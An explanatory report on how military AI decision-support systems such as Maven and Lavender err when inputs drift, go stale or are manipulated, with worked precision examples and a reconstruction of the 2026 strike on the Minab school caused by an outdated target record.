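# Bias and reliability of military AI recommendations when inputs drift or are manipulated

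## What do military AI systems recommend, and on what data?

A military decision support system is software that turns data into assessments or recommendations for a human decision-maker. A recommendation may be a suggested target, a label that marks a radar contact as a threat, or a course of action, the military's term for a plan that states which forces do what, when and with which weapons. Such software dates from the 1970s, when engineers wrote its rules by hand as decision trees. Newer systems learn their rules from data. For example, developers feed a program thousands of aerial images in which people have marked the tanks, and the program adjusts its internal settings until it can mark tanks in unlabeled images.

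*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) reviews a sample of mostly American systems and sorts their proposed tasks into awareness, planning and prediction. Awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy units and spotting odd ship movements. Planning includes picking artillery targets and pairing them with weapons. Prediction includes forecasting political unrest and who would win a battle. The paper urges extra scrutiny of prediction because an enemy commander's next decision, unlike a missile's point of impact, does not follow from well-understood physics.

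Decision support systems differ from autonomous weapons, which have their own military rules. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that can select and engage targets without human input at the time. The Israeli Harpy, a missile that hunts for radars, is an old example. With decision support, a person decides whether to act on the system's output. The paper argues that the main question about a weapon with limited autonomy is whether it works reliably, but that the human role in decision support adds the question of whether the person still exercises judgment or merely passes along the machine's choice.

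### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for combining data and planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The data company Palantir took over as the main industry partner and builds the platform today.

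The Maven Smart System grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In a memo on March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a "program of record", an acquisition program with its own line in the defense budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. One analyst told DefenseScoop that this is as permanent a position as a program can get (*Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2*, 2026). Every US regional command was already using the platform when Feinberg gave the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

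The memo came ten days into Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The number of targets struck reached about 6,000 after 13 days, according to the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, which ran the campaign. By the time a ceasefire took hold after 38 days, the total was more than 13,000, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026). In late November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that Iran was still striking at US forces in the region despite the ceasefire.

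The White House listed seven types of target, such as air defenses and command posts, but the listed numbers account for only roughly 7,500 of the 13,000 targets, and it did not say what the other 5,500 or so were. It is also unclear how much of the pace came from software. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping to strike all 13,000. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) relays an intelligence official's estimate that image recognition raised the number of targets staff could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding a language model raised it to 5,000. But the journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on the project, told Tech Policy Press that a thousand strikes in a day need not be the result of AI. The strike rate gives her some support. US forces struck about 340 targets a day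 over the 38 days, far below the claimed capacity, so something other than Maven's processing speed probably set the pace for most of the campaign.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq invasion, which is widely regarded as the most efficient in US history. The corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the Iraq cell, so far fewer people now handle each item on its way to a strike.

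### From sensor to approval

Suppose an army hides a missile launcher in a shed at the edge of a town. A recommendation to bomb the shed passes through roughly six stages, and different people control the data at each stage.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven takes in drone and satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications. The US military chooses where to point its sensors, but the enemy controls what is in front of them and what is sent over the radio. The data are different when the suspected target is a person. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, an Israeli system that gives people risk scores based on patterns of phone calls, messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of address. Residents and telephone companies produce these data through everyday activity unrelated to targeting.

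Next, a detection model searches the images for anything that resembles the objects it learned to recognize, and a yellow box appears around each match on the user's screen. This stage therefore uses both the live images and the older images from which the model learned, which developers chose, sometimes years before. Under a 2022 division of labor, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles the US government's satellite imagery, produced Maven's image-recognition models. In Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017, the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of local drone footage.

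A correct detection can still mislead. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts the 2019 US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm workers driving home from an olive press, but the US military rejected his claim. The model was right that there was a vehicle, but a vehicle label contains no information about who is inside or where they are going.

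The third stage, data fusion, combines the detection with data from other sources. Software must work out that the shape in the drone video, a radio signal and a radar return all come from the same launcher, then show them as one item on a map. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, and CSIS heard from industry that the number has since risen significantly. Palantir integrates the software, but the feeds belong to many organizations. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such tools his people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. Fusion saves gathering time, but it may also leave analysts knowing less about the data. An analyst who fetched each report by hand knew where it came from and how old it was, which a fused map shows only if the software displays it.

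The shed may also have a stored target record, a database entry that gives its location and purpose. Intelligence staff write these records and have to keep them current. Some strikes depend on them more than others. *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (Lopez, 2026) reports that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets in Iran were "dynamic", meaning they appeared when aircraft were already in the air. The other 9,000 or so were presumably known beforehand, and stored information would have mattered more for those. Maven can use the records to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It also ranks the aircraft or other units that could make the attack by time to strike, distance and fuel, which requires accurate data about the military's own forces as well as the enemy's.

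A language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, can then summarize the case. In Maven, such models answer questions in plain English, work through documents that users upload, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. The model has no independent information about the shed. If an earlier stage has mislabeled it, the model receives the wrong label as fact and may repeat it in a fluent summary. The company that trained the model controls the training data, and users control what they upload.

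The model in a military AI system can change while the rest of the system stays the same. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until a dispute between the company and the Pentagon over limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that all of the Maven work had moved to other models by September 2026. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. His remarks about preference and speed don't show how each model behaves when its input is wrong.

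Human approval is the last stage. Analysts are responsible for validating the labels, and officers are supposed to review every target before anyone orders a strike. They review the output of the earlier stages, which is a box, a label, a place on a ranked list and perhaps a paragraph of summary. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case that the monitoring group based on technology now in use, shows how limited this review can be. An analyst has three minutes to confirm that a man belongs to the enemy army. The analyst cannot read the dialect of the man's text message, has only a machine translation of it, and runs out of time before finishing the evidence.

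In Maven, users can view a recommendation, order the strike and watch the result in the same interface. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that a platform for awareness and a platform for command are "two fundamentally different things", and wanted to see which of them Maven would become. After an attack, the system can process damage reports and generate a new target list within minutes, so an error in one round can become input data for the next.

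### Measuring a wrong recommendation

Bias, in the statistical sense, is error that consistently goes in one direction. A detector that often mistakes trucks for launchers, but seldom launchers for trucks, is biased toward attack. If it made both mistakes equally often and in no pattern, the error would be random. Bias can also mean error that falls more heavily on one group. In the Airwars story, software classifies four people loading crates as "military-aged males" from their size and gait. If analysts treat that label as evidence of fighting, civilian men will bear most of the false accusations. A system can be unbiased in the first sense and heavily biased in the second, because errors that balance out overall may still fall mostly on one group.

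Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended across the conditions in which people use it. A detector that finds nine in ten tanks on a clear day but four in ten through dust is unreliable in dust, regardless of its average detection rate.

Precision is the share of flagged items that really are what the system says they are. It can be low even when a system has a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. It flags 90 of the launchers, a detection rate of 90 percent, and 198 of the 9,900 harmless vehicles, a false-alarm rate of 2 percent. The analyst therefore sees 288 flagged vehicles, of which only 90 are launchers, so precision is 31 percent.

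The general formula, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the proportion of real launchers among all vehicles, is

precision = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Precision therefore depends on how common the targets are as well as on the detector. If ordinary vehicles replace half of the launchers in the area, precision falls to about 18 percent, even though the software and its two error rates have not changed. A single published accuracy figure for a targeting system is of little use unless the reader also knows how rare the targets were in the test.

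Operators can trade one kind of error for another by changing the cutoff score. The fictional army in the Airwars story scores residents from 1 to 10 and classifies anyone at 7 or above as an enemy fighter. Lowering the cutoff to 6 would identify more fighters but also misclassify more civilians.

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 vehicles that a well-calibrated detector labels as launchers with 90 percent confidence, about 90 are launchers. If only 50 are, the detector is overconfident, and an analyst who uses the score to decide which items to double-check will skip many that needed checking.

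### How inputs go bad

A model can pass every test and still give bad advice later because of the data it receives. CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists several data problems, including settings that differ from those in the training data, gaps in sensor coverage and deception. Separating cases in which the world changes, records become outdated or an enemy interferes helps trace how a recommendation goes wrong.

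When the world changes, the learned rule no longer fits the live data, even if the data are accurate. Probasco and colleagues describe a model that learned to find flooded buildings in images of Houston and would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape is different. They also point to 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits and models that had predicted shopping and traffic began to fail. Such change over time is called drift. In the path from sensor to approval, it mainly degrades the detection model and any scoring of people's behavior.

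When data is stale, the system's rule may be sound but the stored fact it relies on is out of date. For example, someone correctly describes a building in a database, the building changes hands, and nobody updates the entry. This apparently happened with the school in Minab, Iran, which was once part of a military base and was hit by a US missile on the first day of the war. In such a case, the detection model can work flawlessly and find a building at the recorded coordinates, but it doesn't establish that the building is still used as recorded.

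Manipulation is a deliberate attempt to make a system err. Evasion alters what a finished system observes, for instance with decoys or doctored images. Spoofing sends false signals, such as fake ship positions. Poisoning corrupts the data that a system learns from or consults for facts. Tests on ordinary data measure how often a model fails by accident, but an opponent who can find the rare inputs that make it fail will supply them on purpose.

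These cases can overlap. An army that moves its launchers every night makes the target database stale without falsifying anything, but if it leaves a plywood launcher in their place, it has also manipulated the data. Each problem still needs its own remedy. New training images help a detector that has never seen the local terrain, but they don't correct an old database entry, which requires someone to look at the site again. A second look through the same camera will not expose a good decoy, so the analyst needs evidence that the enemy does not control.

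## What happens to a recommendation when conditions differ from the training data?

Developers usually measure a detection model's error rates on images from the same collection that supplied its training data. Those rates hold in the field only if conditions there resemble those in the images. Machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in environments consistent with the one they trained in, according to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research center at West Point. Some differences from the training data make a system flag too much, while others make it miss too much.

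### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Let *x* be what the system observes, say an aerial image of a vehicle, and *y* the truth about it, say "military" or "civilian". P(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y) how common each kind of vehicle is. P(x|y) describes what military or civilian vehicles look like, and P(y|x) is the probability that a vehicle with a given appearance is military. A detector is an attempt to estimate P(y|x) from examples. Bayes' rule ties the four together:

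P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x).

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) holds. For example, an army trains a detector on desert footage and then flies its drones over snow. The images are new, but a picture of a tank in snow is still a picture of a tank. It may seem odd that this should hurt, since the rule that the model was supposed to learn hasn't changed. But the model learned only an approximation of the rule, and training made the approximation good only where there were training images. If e(x) is the model's chance of error on an image *x*, then

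overall error rate = Σ P(x) e(x),

summed over all possible images. Snow moves the weight from images on which e(x) is small to images on which it may be large, and on which perhaps nobody ever measured it.

Label shift is a change in P(y) while P(x|y) holds. An armored brigade pulls out of a district and the delivery trucks stay. The few remaining tanks look as they did before, and so do the trucks, so the detection rate *d* and the false-alarm rate *f* stay the same. A flag is nevertheless worth less, because

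odds that a flagged vehicle is military = (odds before looking) × *d*/*f*.

With a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, a flag multiplies the odds that a vehicle is military by 45. If 5 percent of vehicles are military, the odds rise from 1:19 to 45:19, a probability of about 70 percent. An analyst who knew the new proportion could redo this calculation by hand. In a war, though, the number of enemy vehicles in an area is often what the army is using the system to find out.

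Concept drift is a change in P(y|x), so the same observation comes to mean something else. An army that keeps losing its trucks to drones may start to move ammunition in bakery vans. A van looks exactly as it did last month, but it is now more likely to be carrying shells. Neither sharper cameras nor more pictures with last month's labels will help. Bayes' rule implies that label shift also changes P(y|x), so the definitions overlap somewhat. But label shift leaves the appearance of each class unchanged, so adjusting for how common each class has become corrects the score. When the enemy has changed vehicles, someone has to find out which ones it now uses.

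A model whose settings stay fixed loses accuracy when the images it receives, or what those images mean, change. Manson, in conversation with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, describes drift as a tendency of algorithms to lose accuracy with use (Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). But use does not cause the loss, since the model would still treat the same image the same way in ten years.

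### Which way the errors lean

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 vehicles, 500 (5 percent) are military. The model detects 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,500. This gives 450 correct flags and 190 false ones, so its precision is 450/640, or about 70 percent. The table compares this starting point with four changes in the world, using the same software in every row.

| Situation | Correct flags | False flags | Military vehicles missed | Precision |
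| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test conditions | 450 | 190 | 50 | 70% |
| Label shift: only 1% of vehicles are military | 90 | 198 | 10 | 31% |
| Covariate shift: new terrain cuts detection to 60% and raises false alarms to 6% | 300 | 570 | 200 | 34% |
| Concept drift: half of the military drivers switch to civilian trucks | 230 | 190 | 270 | 55% |
| Concept drift: 500 civilians buy old army trucks | 450 | 630 | 50 | 42% |

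When military vehicles become rare, precision falls to 90/288, or 31 percent, the same figure as in the launcher example above. The model wrongly flags about 20 civilian vehicles for each military vehicle it misses, compared with about 4 under test conditions. A commander who tracked only overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 vehicles classified correctly, would see a slight improvement, from 97.6 to 97.9 percent, because civilian vehicles are easier to classify and there are now more of them.

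The new terrain lowers precision to almost the same level, 300/870 or 34 percent, but the model also misses 200 military vehicles instead of 10. An analyst who saw only the flags could not tell these two situations apart. A change in terrain can also raise only one kind of error. If snow hides tanks, so that detection drops to 60 percent while false alarms stay at 2 percent, the model misses more threats but precision is still 61 percent. If the new ground has many vehicle-shaped rocks, so that false alarms rise to 6 percent while detection stays the same, precision is 44 percent and the model misses no more vehicles than before.

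The concept-drift rows assume that the model classifies trucks only by their appearance. It therefore flags only 2 percent of soldiers in civilian trucks, which is the civilian rate, and 90 percent of civilians in old army trucks, which is the military rate.

Label shift can also make real targets more common. At the start of an offensive, perhaps 20 percent of the vehicles on a road are military. Precision then rises to 92 percent, but an unflagged vehicle is nearly five times as likely to be military as it was under test conditions. A detector with fixed error rates therefore tends to miss more threats when an enemy arrives in force. As a bombing campaign destroys the real targets, a larger share of the detector's flags will be false, so other things being equal, planners should trust each new flag less.

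Older systems with hand-written rules can also produce more false alarms than correct warnings when real threats are rare. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Acting on that classification, the battery's crew shot down the jet, killing both people on board. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that a Royal Air Force inquiry blamed several factors, including how Patriot classified targets and the rules for firing. Friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered Iraqi missiles, so even a small false-alarm rate could make a "missile" label more likely wrong than right.

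### Why a failing model can stay confident

Many detectors report a percentage next to each label. It looks like an estimate of how likely the label is to be true, but the software calculates it by comparing the available labels with one another. For each label the model computes a raw score, which is higher the more the image matches the patterns for that label. With two labels, "launcher" with raw score *a* and "truck" with raw score *b*, the usual formula is

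confidence in "launcher" = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)).

The model's stated confidence depends only on the difference between its scores for the two labels. Suppose a clear image from a familiar angle scores 6.0 for launcher and 3.8 for truck. The difference is 2.2, and the stated confidence is 90 percent. An image from an unfamiliar angle scores 1.2 for launcher and −1.0 for truck. Both labels fit much worse, but the difference is still 2.2, so the confidence is still 90 percent. The formula has no term for an image that resembles nothing in the training data. Developers can calibrate the percentages to match the model's record on test images, but the calibrated percentages are reliable only to the extent that the test images resemble those from the field.

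The best-known military example is an experimental Air Force target recognizer. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article from December 2021, reports an account of the test by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. The program performed well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile in slanted views from a single sensor. Staff then had it search for several missiles in data from another sensor, viewed from almost straight above. Its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", Simpson said, while its stated confidence was 90 percent. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and found the misplaced confidence more worrying than the low accuracy.

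If the 25 percent applies to the program's detections, about 75 of every 100 were wrong, whereas its stated confidence implied 10. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed at once, so which change lowered its accuracy can't be determined from the test. Simpson also didn't separate false alarms from misses, so it is unknown whether the program tended to report too many missiles or too few. Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25 percent "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment, not combat. The former Navy pilot and researcher Missy Cummings told Defense One that this sort of failure arises when training data contain too much from one vantage point and too little from others. Armed forces find that hard to avoid because they have plenty of overhead imagery but few pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from other angles.

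Not every change causes such a collapse. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) tested five standard image classifiers on pictures degraded in ten ways. With blur, accuracy fell roughly in a straight line and then leveled off far above random guessing. With many small obstructions, such as snow, it also fell steadily before leveling off. The paper argues that testers should measure how fast performance declines as inputs move away from the training data. That works when the change can be measured on a scale, such as the amount of blur. A new sensor or type of vehicle has no obvious scale, and testers may have no examples of it.

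A single successful trial is weak evidence that a model will work in other conditions. The Pentagon rates new technology on a nine-step readiness scale. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) point out that a model could reach step seven, a prototype working in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs outside its training data. Their paper is an argument and contains no measurements, but Maven's history supports it.

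### Maven outside the desert

Early accuracy figures for Maven are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials in the Middle East, the detector identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, writes that early detections were wrong more than half the time. Both could be true, since overall accuracy can be high while precision is low. Many of the known mistakes were false alarms. The software labeled clouds over Somalia as flying school buses, and in Afghanistan in 2018 it labeled trees as people and rocks as buildings, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the same book.

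Military Times cites a 2024 Bloomberg report that put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, falling below 30 percent in bad conditions, and human analysts' at 84 percent. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) records that in May 2024 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said the agency's models met or exceeded human performance. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to test such claims because it had no human baseline. Team members also thought the comparison unfair, since an algorithm can search far more ground than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking. One test on drone video gave their objection some support, as Maven detected a shepherd in under a second and the analyst watching the same feed needed 40 seconds.

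Models can become less reliable in unfamiliar surroundings. Models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people stood in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Some of the objects were different too, so the background may not explain the whole drop.

In Ukraine in early 2022, the algorithms faced several changes at once. They had trouble with snow and with Russian tanks, and detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. They also failed to tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage after an attack. Counting a wreck as a working tank overstates the enemy's strength and may prompt a second strike on the wreck, while counting a working tank as a wreck hides a threat.

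The Americans responded by collecting more satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had companies such as Microsoft and Amazon retrain the algorithms, sometimes overnight. Scores began to recover, but training one algorithm could take 10,000 accurately labeled images, and the team cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Long after its first deployment there, Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometer. At that rate, analysts searching 100 square kilometers would have to dismiss 1,000 false detections. The corps running the effort passed 267 points of interest to Ukraine on its record day, so people were presumably discarding many detections.

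Retraining works, but it needs examples of the new conditions, which are often available only after the fighting starts. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a routine 90-day cycle for developing and testing Maven. That is more than twice the length of the 38-day air campaign against Iran. The paper also describes soldiers who noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with developers to improve it. Some fixes can be made overnight, but only after someone notices the problem.

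### Recent evidence from 2025 and 2026

CSIS writes that by all accounts Maven performs dramatically better than in 2023 and 2024, but gives no recognition rates for unfamiliar weather, sensors or regions. The most specific recent evidence concerns the Pacific. In 2023 the US military began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and by 2025 it could show the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognized a Chinese destroyer. Manson reports that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". On boats with a single camera, a drop of ocean spray can interrupt tracking.

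Manson reports that some planners think errors matter less at sea, because commercial ships would have time to leave a declared war zone and nearly everything left in it would be hostile. This argument concerns P(y), here the share of vessels that are hostile, and it holds when that share is high. If 80 percent of vessels are hostile, even the weakened detector from the new-terrain example, with 60 percent detection and 6 percent false alarms, has a precision of about 98 percent. If only 20 percent are hostile, because fishing crews stayed or never heard the warning, precision is 71 percent. The plan's safety depends mostly on whether civilians have left, which the detector can't establish.

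Researchers are also looking for failures that average accuracy hides. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) uses vision-language models, which can describe images in words, to find groups of images on which a classifier fails systematically. It compares the method's results on pictures of dog breeds and on several collections of military vehicle images, and notes that military data are of lower quality and cover far fewer environments. Suppose a classifier is right on 95 percent of clear images and 40 percent of foggy ones. If a tenth of the test images are foggy, it scores 89.5 percent. In a region where half the images are foggy, it would score 67.5 percent, which a tester who knew both rates could have predicted.

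### Lavender and the meaning of a phone

Scoring a person as a suspected fighter is harder than recognizing a tank, because people can usually agree on what is a tank but may dispute who is a fighter. Even with Maven's images, military volunteers labeled inconsistently, and some scrawled expletives on the pictures out of frustration. In systems that score people, a careless label can put a whole category of civilians among the training examples of the enemy.

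The targets are also rare. Skynet, a US program that Nadibaidze and colleagues describe, scored people in Pakistan from phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. Suppose a program like this screened a million phone users, 100 of them couriers, and it detected 90 percent of the couriers and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 couriers and about 1,000 other people, so only about 8 percent of those flagged would be couriers. A small error rate therefore offers little protection when almost everyone is innocent, though the scores were probably only one part of how the US chose targets.

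Lavender, the Israeli system that gives people in Gaza risk scores, is the most disputed case. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024, from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The error rate came from a manual check of several hundred names early in the war. The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack, and gave no error rate.

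If the 10 percent held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The true number could be higher. One of Abraham's sources said that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defense workers. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defense worker as a correct result, and the 10 percent would not include that error.

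The war also changed what the data meant. Abraham's sources said that people in Gaza kept changing phones or giving them to relatives and friends, and that the system sometimes flagged a person whose phone had once belonged to a Hamas operative. This is an example of concept drift, since the same number now identifies a different person. Frequent changes of address, another reported input, would also have lost their meaning. Suppose 200 of 10,000 residents are fighters, and that in peacetime half of the fighters but only 2 percent of the others move often. About 34 percent of frequent movers are then fighters. Once the war has driven 90 percent of both groups from their homes, the share falls to 2 percent. A model trained on peacetime data would still treat each move as evidence that someone is a fighter.

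Phone data may have distorted the estimate of civilian harm as well. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which criticizes the use of undertested AI in Gaza, describes how data from nearby cell towers was used to count the civilians in an area. If people have lost their phones or cannot charge them, such a count will tend to be too low. The paper warns that errors accumulate from one stage of an attack to the next. Here they would all understate the number of civilians at risk, because displacement and shared phones would put more civilians on the list of suspects, and dead batteries would leave civilians near those suspects out of the count.

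## How did an outdated record contribute to the strike on the Minab school?

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southeastern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, and the US targeting database still listed it as military. That stored entry misled the military because nobody had corrected it in the ten years or so since it became outdated. In Gaza, by contrast, the meaning of live data such as phone numbers changed during the war.

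The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so most accounts of what went wrong inside the military come from unnamed officials. These accounts conflict on some details.

### From naval base to school

The New York Times (2026) compared satellite images and found that a fence had gone up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016. Nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website, and Reuters (2026) consulted archived copies of it.

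The base next to the school was still in use. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, according to Stewart and Zengerle (2026). Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* found that some of the pupils were children of Guard officers who worked at the base, and others were local children from Minab. US planners therefore had a military reason to attack the buildings around the school. A record that treated the whole compound as a naval facility would have been accurate for most of the compound but not for the school.

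### Why nobody corrected the record

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the database that US commands use to develop targets. Each site has an identification number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. One person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the Minab site was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Nobody seems sure which, and that uncertainty may partly explain why the entry was outdated.

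The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the database's automated replacement is years behind schedule. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

In 2019 an analyst noticed that the Minab site seemed to have become a school and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not connected to the targeting database, so the note never reached the people who developed targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating the entry, according to press reports cited in a letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). A US official confirmed to the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school but the target developers did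 not know of it.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, the pictures dated from about 2019, when the wall, the entrances and the play area were already there. Someone could have found the mistake without newer pictures by examining these for signs of civilian use, but would then have had to enter the finding in the right database.

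Several things made that less likely. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

The military also keeps "no-strike lists" of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, which should catch a mistaken entry on a target list. But Wes Bryant, a former official at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that these lists were known to be out of date. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then cut the center's staff, which stopped its work updating them. If a barracks becomes a school and neither list is updated, the building stays on the target list and the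 no-strike list doesn't catch the mistake.

### How the school reached the strike list

Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* describes the usual procedure, citing a former senior defense official. Specialists designate a building as a target years ahead, with several layers of oversight. After that, the entry may go unreviewed until the military considers a strike. Planners then generate lists from the database in Maven, sometimes with the help of a language model, and can sort them by criteria such as distance or the probability of destroying the target. None of these criteria depends on whether the building is still military, so a barracks that has become a school can rank as high as it did before.

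Early reports differed on what the military thought it was hitting. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA had coded the school building as a military target, and that Central Command officers used this outdated data to create the coordinates. One person told The Washington Post that the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot in the area and did not know whether the missile had hit the wrong building. If the missile had been meant for a real depot and missed, the cause would have been bad aim or wrong coordinates rather than an outdated record. Later reporting mostly supports the outdated record as the explanation.

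Senior commanders apparently bypassed warnings about old intelligence when they approved the strikes. CNN reported in July that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued alerts for officers to re-verify it (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). Two of CNN's sources said the commanders bypassed the alerts for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). The senators object that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. That seems fair, since the United States chose when to attack. But hundreds of sites were added to the target set in those last weeks, so the staff who might have rechecked old entries also had many new ones to process.

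Commanders can also request target vetting, a review of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, but US doctrine doesn't require it. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is still unclear whether anyone requested it. Legal advisers also review targets, and a three-star commander usually approves them, though nobody has said publicly who approved this one. If a record describes a school as a naval facility, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still clear the attack. The duty to verify targets covers whether that description is accurate, and Human Rights Watch (2026) says the US military failed to meet that duty.

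### The attack and the number of dead

After bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., the teachers in Minab thought it safest to send the children home and started phoning parents. The exact time of the strike is uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45, but one father told The Washington Post that he reached the school around 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the first missile hit. Video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school, and the US is the only country in the war that uses Tomahawks.

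A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Published death tolls vary considerably.

| Origin of the figure | Dead | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital doctors, on the day | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Associated Press |
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva | 150 students | Reuters |
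| UN fact-finding mission | 157, including 123 children | EconoTimes |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | Associated Press |
| A separate UN communication in July | At least 168, not a final count | EconoTimes |
| Iranian state media, soon after the strike | 168 in total | Associated Press |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 168 children and 14 adults | Cohen |
| Iranian officials | At least 175 | The New York Times |
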